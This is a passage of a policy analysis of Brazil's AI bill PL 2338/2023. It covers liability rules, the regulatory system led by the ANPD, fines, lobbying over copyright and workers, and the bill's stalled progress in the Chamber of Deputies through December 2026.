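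The Senate text mostly refers courts to existing law. Article 35 leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Protection Code, which already makes suppliers strictly liable for most defective products and services. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. The Civil Code normally requires fault, but imposes strict liability where an activity is inherently risky for others. Judges choosing between fault and strict liability must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, so they could hold the operator of a high-risk system strictly liable, but this is not guaranteed.

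Article 37 requires the judge to shift the burden of proof if the victim is at a serious disadvantage in proving the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

*A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) makes the fullest case for going back to strict liability. Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, argues that victims often cannot find out how an opaque system reached its result or which company in the chain was responsible. Strict liability would also make companies bear the cost of the risks they create, giving them a reason to assess those risks beforehand. Without clear rules, judges will decide case by case, and victims who can afford technical experts will do better.

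Others wanted strict liability while the Senate was still drafting. Idec (2024), a consumer group, argued that shifting the burden of proof would not be enough. It added that the Constitution already makes public bodies and private providers of public services strictly liable, so a weaker rule for them would be unconstitutional. Pro-Música Brasil (2024) published a letter to senators asking for strict liability for AI developers, with the burden of proof always on them. (It represents record companies, which might well end up suing those developers.)

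Brazilian law already covers harm caused by new technologies, which is one argument against strict liability for high-risk AI systems. Mulholland cites two civil-law scholars, Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argue that new questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. Strict liability could also discourage companies from making useful high-risk systems, such as diagnostic tools, even if they take every reasonable precaution. Because companies initially classify their own systems, tying liability to the risk category would give them another reason to avoid the high-risk label.

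Mulholland's main example is a lawsuit by a professional announcer over an advertising campaign for a São Paulo shopping centre. He alleged that an AI tool had used his voice without permission. The trial court dismissed the claim because the defendant had shown that the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the state appeals court overturned that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland reads the appeals decision as judges filling a gap in the law, but the court was able to fill it under existing rules, and strict liability would not have settled whether the voice was the announcer's.

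Strict liability leaves in place the difficulty of proving causation, which much of Mulholland's article is about, and this is a wider problem with the argument. Mulholland also discusses presuming the causal link in some cases, which would address the difficulty more directly. Article 37 could have a similar effect, since it covers all the requirements of liability. Mulholland describes it as a mere possibility, but its wording is mandatory once judges find that its conditions are met.

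The Senate's change therefore matters most to people who are not consumers. A shopper injured by a defective delivery robot or a person wrongly denied a state benefit would probably have a strict-liability claim under either version. The rejected job applicant would have had one under the 2023 text, but under the Senate text would probably have to rely on the Civil Code and ask the judge to shift the burden of proof. There is a fairly good case for restoring strict liability for private employers' high-risk systems.

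Mulholland also argues that Brazil is moving away from an international trend, and cites the EU AI Act. But that Act sets no rules on compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have kept fault-based claims but made evidence easier to obtain and let courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. It covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help a rejected job applicant.

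### The regulators

The 2023 text left it to the government to designate one authority to enforce the law. In 2024 the Senate replaced that plan with the SIA. According to Data Privacy Brasil, businesses in several industries had wanted sector regulators to play a larger role, to avoid concentrating power in one new agency.

The ANPD would coordinate the SIA, write general rules and represent Brazil in international AI bodies. The sector agencies include Anatel (telecommunications), Anvisa (health products) and the Central Bank. A regulatory cooperation council (CRIA) and a committee of scientists and other experts (CECIA) would advise them.

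Under this arrangement, regulators who understand medicine would oversee medical AI, but standards could differ between industries. How much they differed would depend largely on how firmly the ANPD coordinated the other regulators.

Companies would have to report serious incidents. The 2023 text listed risks to life and physical safety, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. Under that text, the regulator would set the reporting deadline and could order a company to limit the damage. Senator Mara Gabrilli later asked that companies with a sector regulator report each incident only once, under that regulator's rules. Gomes partly accepted the proposal by giving sector agencies a larger role. EU law sets the deadlines itself, normally 15 days for high-risk systems, ten after a death, and two for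 the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Regulators could also run sandboxes, in which companies test new systems for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Small firms, startups and research institutions would get priority. Under the 2023 text, applicants had to show how the project was innovative, what benefits it offered and how they would wind it down. Article 38 keeps participants liable for any harm they cause during the tests.

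### Fines

The 2023 text capped fines at R$50 million per violation and, for a private company, at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The Senate text keeps both figures. A private company's fine must stay within both limits, so the lower one applies, although the common shorthand "R$50 million or 2%" sounds like a choice between them.

A company with R$1 billion in revenue could pay at most R$20 million, or 2% of its revenue, for one violation. For a company with R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, so the R$50 million ceiling applies instead, which is 0.5% of its revenue. The two limits are equal at R$2.5 billion in revenue, and above that the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue.

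EU fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. The EU applies the higher of the two limits to all but smaller companies, whereas Brazil applies the lower. For a company with R$10 billion in revenue, all of it from Brazil, 7% would be R$700 million, fourteen times the Brazilian maximum.

Large companies might therefore treat a Brazilian fine as a modest cost, though several violations could bring several fines. They may worry more about the other penalties. Under the 2023 text, regulators could publicise a violation, ban a company from sandboxes for up to five years, forbid it to process certain databases, or suspend an AI system temporarily or permanently. Gomes rejected amendments that would have stopped regulators from combining penalties.

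### Can Congress give the ANPD this job?

The SIA also faces a constitutional objection. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to laws that give existing bodies new tasks, and has held that the president's signature does not make such a law valid. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023. The 2023 text reduced the problem by letting the government choose the authority, but the Senate text names the ANPD and creates CRIA and CECIA.

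The government acted on this objection. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) records that a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, was introduced in the Chamber on 8 December 2025. CGI.br (2026) explains that the government wanted to avoid a defect in the law arising from who had proposed it.

The companion bill would create a similar SIA but put a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at its head. The CBIA, made up of the data protection authority (ANPD) and five ministries, would also supervise national AI policy. The ANPD would still issue general rules and have full powers over activities without their own regulator. Ministers would gain influence over a system that the Senate text places under the ANPD. That could help align regulation with industrial policy, but it could also expose regulators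 to political pressure.

The ANPD had also become a regulatory agency by December 2025, according to IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025). Brazilian law gives such agencies autonomy in their decisions and their directors fixed terms, so the ANPD is now better placed to resist that pressure. The constitutional objection remains, however, because Congress would still be giving an executive body new tasks.

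The two bills depend on each other. If only PL 2338/2023 passed and the Supreme Court struck down its chapter on the SIA, people could still take their claims to court, but no agency would have clear authority to impose the fines. If only PL 6237/2025 passed, Brazil would have a network of AI regulators without the rights and risk rules they are meant to enforce.

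## Lobbying over the bill and the delay in the Chamber of Deputies

Most of the lobbying was about who would bear the bill's costs, rather than the constitutional objection, which concerns the regulators. Industry groups wanted fewer duties and more time to discuss them. Musicians, publishers and film producers wanted payment for the works that companies use to train AI. Unions wanted a say in how employers use AI, and digital rights groups wanted stronger protections for the public. Each group got part of what it wanted from the Senate, and many of the same arguments resumed in the Chamber in 2025.

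### What industry asked for

Business groups first asked for more time. In November 2023, *Carta aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023) objected that the Senate was moving too fast. The coalition behind this open letter included ABES, which represents software companies, and ALAI, a Latin American internet association to which Google and Meta belong.

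By September 2024 the requests were more specific. Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) is the transcript of that month's hearing on self-regulation. Christina Aires, a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), said that factories could not compete without AI, which they already used as ordinary software, often without personal data. Courtney Lang spoke for ITI, a US trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, objected to a requirement in the draft of the time that companies assess every AI system they built or used and keep the record for five years.

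| Request in September 2024 | Made by | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt development and testing before market entry | CNI, Prado | Adopted, except for tests under real conditions |
| Relax the preliminary assessment | CNI, Prado | Voluntary for most systems |
| Exempt narrow procedural tasks from high risk | ITI | Adopted |
| Leave detailed rules to sector regulators | CNI | Largely adopted, with the ANPD coordinating |
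| Regulate only high-risk uses | CNI | Rejected, though other uses carry few duties |
| Make the high-risk list exhaustive | CNI | Rejected; regulators can add uses |
| Delete the articles on affected people's rights | ITI | Rejected, but the stronger rights cover only high-risk systems |
| Stop requiring companies to publish the conclusions of impact assessments | Prado | Rejected, subject to trade secrets |

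Industry got much of what it wanted on paperwork and timing, but less on the bill's scope. André Fernandes, a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, complained to Brasil de Fato that many duties had become mere "good practices" and that many AI uses were no longer on the high-risk list.

A match between a request and the final text does not prove that the request caused the change. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records that Gomes credited other senators' amendments when he presented his new version on 28 November 2024. For example, he attributed the exemption for early development to Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, who may have taken the idea from CNI, the EU AI Act (which has a similar exemption) or their own staff.

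The evidence on the delay is stronger. Gomes said the committee's repeated extensions were a response to appeals for more time from all sectors of society. So the requests worked, although they did not come only from business.

Some of Google's lobbying is on record. In May 2024 Doron Avni, a Google vice-president, met the science minister, Luciana Santos, and told her that Brazil should be "bold and responsible", according to Congresso em Foco's *Google defende regulamentação ousada e responsável para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. A Google manager also spoke at a Senate hearing that July. In December, Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and CNI among those resisting the bill. An opinion article on the same site blamed technology companies and CNI for a failed committee vote, and the economic ministries for the government's softer position. That account is plausible, but it relies partly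 on inferring influence from the result.

### Recommendation systems

Gomes's 2024 drafts had expanded the 2023 text's high-risk list to include the large automated systems that online platforms use to recommend content and keep people engaged. Platforms would have had to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights and publish the conclusions. The argument for this is that a few companies' systems influence what millions of people read and watch, while outsiders can see little of how they work.

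Opponents argued that the subject belonged in other legislation. At the September hearing Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, said that a law about a tool should leave out matters covered by other laws, and gave the separate bill on fake news as an example. Opposition senators also saw a threat to freedom of expression. That objection is stronger against the provisions on the integrity of information, which might have pushed platforms to judge what is true, than against an impact assessment, which would not have told them which posts to remove.

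When the committee postponed its vote on 3 December 2024, government and opposition senators were disputing two points in the report, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. The final negotiations that month removed recommendation systems from the list and left them to a separate law.

Google and Meta clearly gained from the removal, since both run such systems. But opposition senators had their own reasons for wanting it, and Gomes needed their agreement to pass the bill, so the removal alone doesn't show whether the companies' lobbying caused it.

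### Payment for training AI

The Senate text requires developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they used and to pay the owners. Owners may negotiate individually or collectively, and the payment should reflect the AI company's size. Owners may also forbid the use of their works. Research and educational institutions, museums, archives and libraries can analyse works for non-commercial purposes without permission.

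Brazil would go further than the EU, where companies may generally mine data from works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. EU law imposes no general duty to pay owners for training on their works.

In April 2024, Pro-Música Brasil and other creative groups asked senators for full transparency about how companies develop generative AI. In the Chamber, rights holders such as EGEDA Brasil, which collects royalties for audiovisual works, made submissions on the copyright rules. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for Data Privacy Brasil, describes the dispute over these rules as one of the most heated there. Cultural and publishing groups wanted to keep payment for the use of works in training. Most technology companies replied that licensing so many works in advance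 was impractical. They proposed an electronic opt-out, with payment based on a model's outputs or made through a collective scheme.

Prado had made a similar case in the Senate. He argued that access to more data makes AI systems safer and more reliable, and that equally strict copyright rules might have prevented search engines from developing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a search engine usually sends readers to the original work, whereas a chatbot's answer can replace it.

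The proposed opt-out also puts the burden on creators, who must know about it and use it in time. It does little for a writer whose books have already been used to train a model. Payment based on outputs would be hard to calculate, because it's often unclear which works contributed to a particular answer. A collective fee would avoid tracing individual works, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

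CNI's objection to the payment rule is stronger. CNI warns that restrictions on training could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on foreign systems. If a foreign company can train its model abroad without paying and then sell it in Brazil, the rule would mainly burden developers who train in Brazil. Scaling payments to company size would help small developers but would not remove the advantage of training abroad.

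Rights holders won this dispute in the Senate, which is evidence against the idea that technology companies dictated the text, but they have not yet won it in Congress as a whole. At a Senate debate on the same issues in August 2026, specialists and government representatives were still asking for rules that protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

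### Protections for workers

Eight union confederations, writing jointly as Centrais Sindicais, supported the 2023 text. They welcomed its rights to explanation and human review, and asked that employers and unions negotiate over AI's effects on jobs, contracts, promotions and dismissals. They also criticised the text for leaving the government to set up a regulator.

CNI put more weight on training. Aires told senators that the best way to protect workers was to teach them to use AI so that they could move into other jobs. Training would help workers whose jobs disappear, but not those whom a faulty AI system rates badly.

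The Senate text covers the second problem better, because its rights to an explanation and human review apply to decisions about workers. On job losses, it mostly tells regulators and the labour ministry to write guidelines for reducing harm to workers, encouraging training and valuing collective bargaining. Employers would not have to negotiate before introducing an AI system.

SEESP, an engineers' union, said in December 2024 that the right to human review lacked detail, that union federations had no seat in the SIA and that the bill had no specific rules for digital platforms. The complaint about platforms is fair, although the high-risk rules might cover a delivery app that uses AI to rate or remove its couriers. Overall, the unions got useful protection against individual decisions but little power over whether employers adopt AI.

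### Would the bill drive innovation abroad?

Industry's general argument is that complying with the bill would be expensive, that Brazilian companies would bear the cost, and that innovation would therefore move abroad. CNI made this argument most fully in slides for the Chamber committee, Pastl Pontes's *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema* (2025). The slides predict higher costs, lost investment and an exodus of skilled people, and conclude that Brazilians will become mere consumers of AI, but they give no figures to support these claims.

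Compliance may be expensive, since the duties for high-risk systems would take staff time and probably legal advice. But Prado's best example of excessive cost was the compulsory assessment of every system, which the Senate made voluntary for most of them. In slides, Pastl Pontes also objects that the bill regulates AI from its conception, although the Senate text excludes most work done before a system reaches the market.

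Some of the slides' examples are also weak. One is automated vehicles that move goods around factories, but the high-risk entry for autonomous vehicles covers only those in public spaces. A system that detects drowsy drivers is harder to judge because an employer might also use it to evaluate workers.

A foreign company selling high-risk AI in Brazil would have the same duties as a local one, so the claim that Brazilian companies would bear the cost is only partly right. Fixed costs would be a heavier burden for small companies, more of which are likely to be Brazilian. CGI.br notes that the bill provides for different criteria for small firms and startups that develop the national technology industry, and for simpler rules for some research and public-interest projects. These provisions address the concern in principle, but how much they help depends on what regulators write.

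The last step, that innovation would move abroad, is the weakest. A company that wants Brazilian customers would still have to follow the high-risk rules if it moved its office abroad. It might avoid the payment rule by training its models abroad, so the argument is stronger for copyright than for the rest of the bill. Investors could also avoid Brazil because they are unsure how regulators will apply the law, but CNI offers no example of a company that has left or cancelled a project for this reason.

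Supporters of the bill say that Brazil does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) cite Pix, the popular instant payment system that Brazil's central bank created and regulates. (Bioni and Mendes both helped write the jurists' draft.) Pix shows that a Brazilian regulator can promote innovation, but it is weak evidence about what an impact assessment would cost a startup, because the central bank built a shared payment system rather than imposing paperwork on other people's products.

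At the September 2024 hearing, Ronaldo Lemos, a director of ITS Rio, compared the bill to a football team made up only of defenders, because it dealt with risk and neglected competitiveness and training for workers. He also complained that the government's AI plan promoted AI in health while the bill treated much of it as high-risk. The government could still promote such systems, since they would remain legal under the bill. But Lemos was right that rules on risk will not by themselves create a Brazilian AI industry.

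On this evidence, the bill would probably raise costs for small companies with high-risk products and could discourage some model training in Brazil. CNI has shown far too little to support its prediction of a general exodus.

### The Chamber's committee

The Chamber treated the Senate's work as open to revision. In an interview for Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), Luísa Canziani, who was about to chair the new special committee on the bill, promised a more technical debate with developers and business. The committee began work on 20 May 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

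The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, seminars around the country until November, a report by 25 November, and a committee vote in November or December.

Rodrigues and colleagues studied eleven hearings with outside speakers, held between 10 June and 30 September. They reported that, on average, business made up 33.1% of participation at each hearing, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and academia 15%. The academic figure looks like a mistake, because the study's percentages for each hearing average 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%.

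Civil society's average share of speakers depends heavily on the two copyright hearings, where it supplied 40% and 80% of them. Without those hearings, its average falls to about 13%, while that of business rises to 36%. At the hearing on competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from business and the rest from government. Business therefore had more chances to make its case on most subjects, though speaking at a hearing does not guarantee influence.

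The regional seminars began on 10 October. Canziani said they would cover successful uses of AI in Brazil, which suggests the committee was at least as interested in promoting the technology as in restricting it.

Ribeiro has given only a few hints about his text. At a forum in Lisbon in June 2026 he called for a "living law", according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that can change with the technology, perhaps with more left to regulators. Two weeks later he asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on data-centre incentives but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Neither remark shows what he would do about payment for content used to train AI, recommendation systems or workers.

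### Missed dates and the position in December 2026

The committee missed its first deadline by a wide margin. Ribeiro's report was due in November 2025, and he was still writing it on 9 June 2026, when Hugo Motta ruled out a vote that week. Besides the unfinished report and the need to talk to the Senate, Motta mentioned a blocked agenda, Lins reported. (Bills that the president has marked as urgent can stop the Chamber from voting on most other legislation once their deadline passes.)

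Motta's decision to seek an agreement first gave the Senate's leaders an informal influence over the text before the deputies had voted on it.

In July the Chamber put off the vote until after the October elections. Startupi noted that companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict AI rules for the campaign. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as continuing to work on the bill during the campaign.

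The Senate had done something similar in July 2024, when Carlos Viana postponed the committee's vote and said he wanted it to take place after that October's municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). The Senate passed the bill within ten weeks of those elections.

Lobbying may have contributed to the Chamber's delay, since groups that oppose the bill gain from each postponement, but there are too many other possible explanations to assume that it did. Ribeiro, the rapporteur, had not finished his report, which has to deal with the 37 other bills that the Chamber has attached to PL 2338/2023. The government also introduced its companion bill after the report's original deadline, and an election was approaching.

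The bill was still awaiting a vote on 19 November 2026. By 6 December, there was no sign that Ribeiro had published a report or that a vote had been scheduled. In November, the bill's supporters were also pushing PL 4675/2025, a separate proposal on competition and large technology companies. Progress on that proposal would not advance the AI bill.

The congressional session ends on 22 December. Motta could still bring the AI bill straight to the full Chamber, with Ribeiro presenting his report there instead of in committee, but deputies would have only about two weeks to settle disputes that the committee has not settled in eighteen months. If they changed the text, the Senate would also have to vote again, so the bill is very unlikely to become law this year.

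The bill would remain pending when the new Congress sits in February 2027, because the Chamber's rule for archiving many unfinished bills at the end of each four-year term exempts those that came from the Senate. The special committee ends with the term, however, so the Chamber's next president would have to set up another one or take the bill directly to a vote. Ribeiro's unfinished work would have no formal standing, although a new rapporteur could use it.

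The Senate's membership will also change. Voters filled 54 of its 81 seats in October, so the senators who would vote on the deputies' changes may not accept an agreement that Motta reaches with the current leaders.
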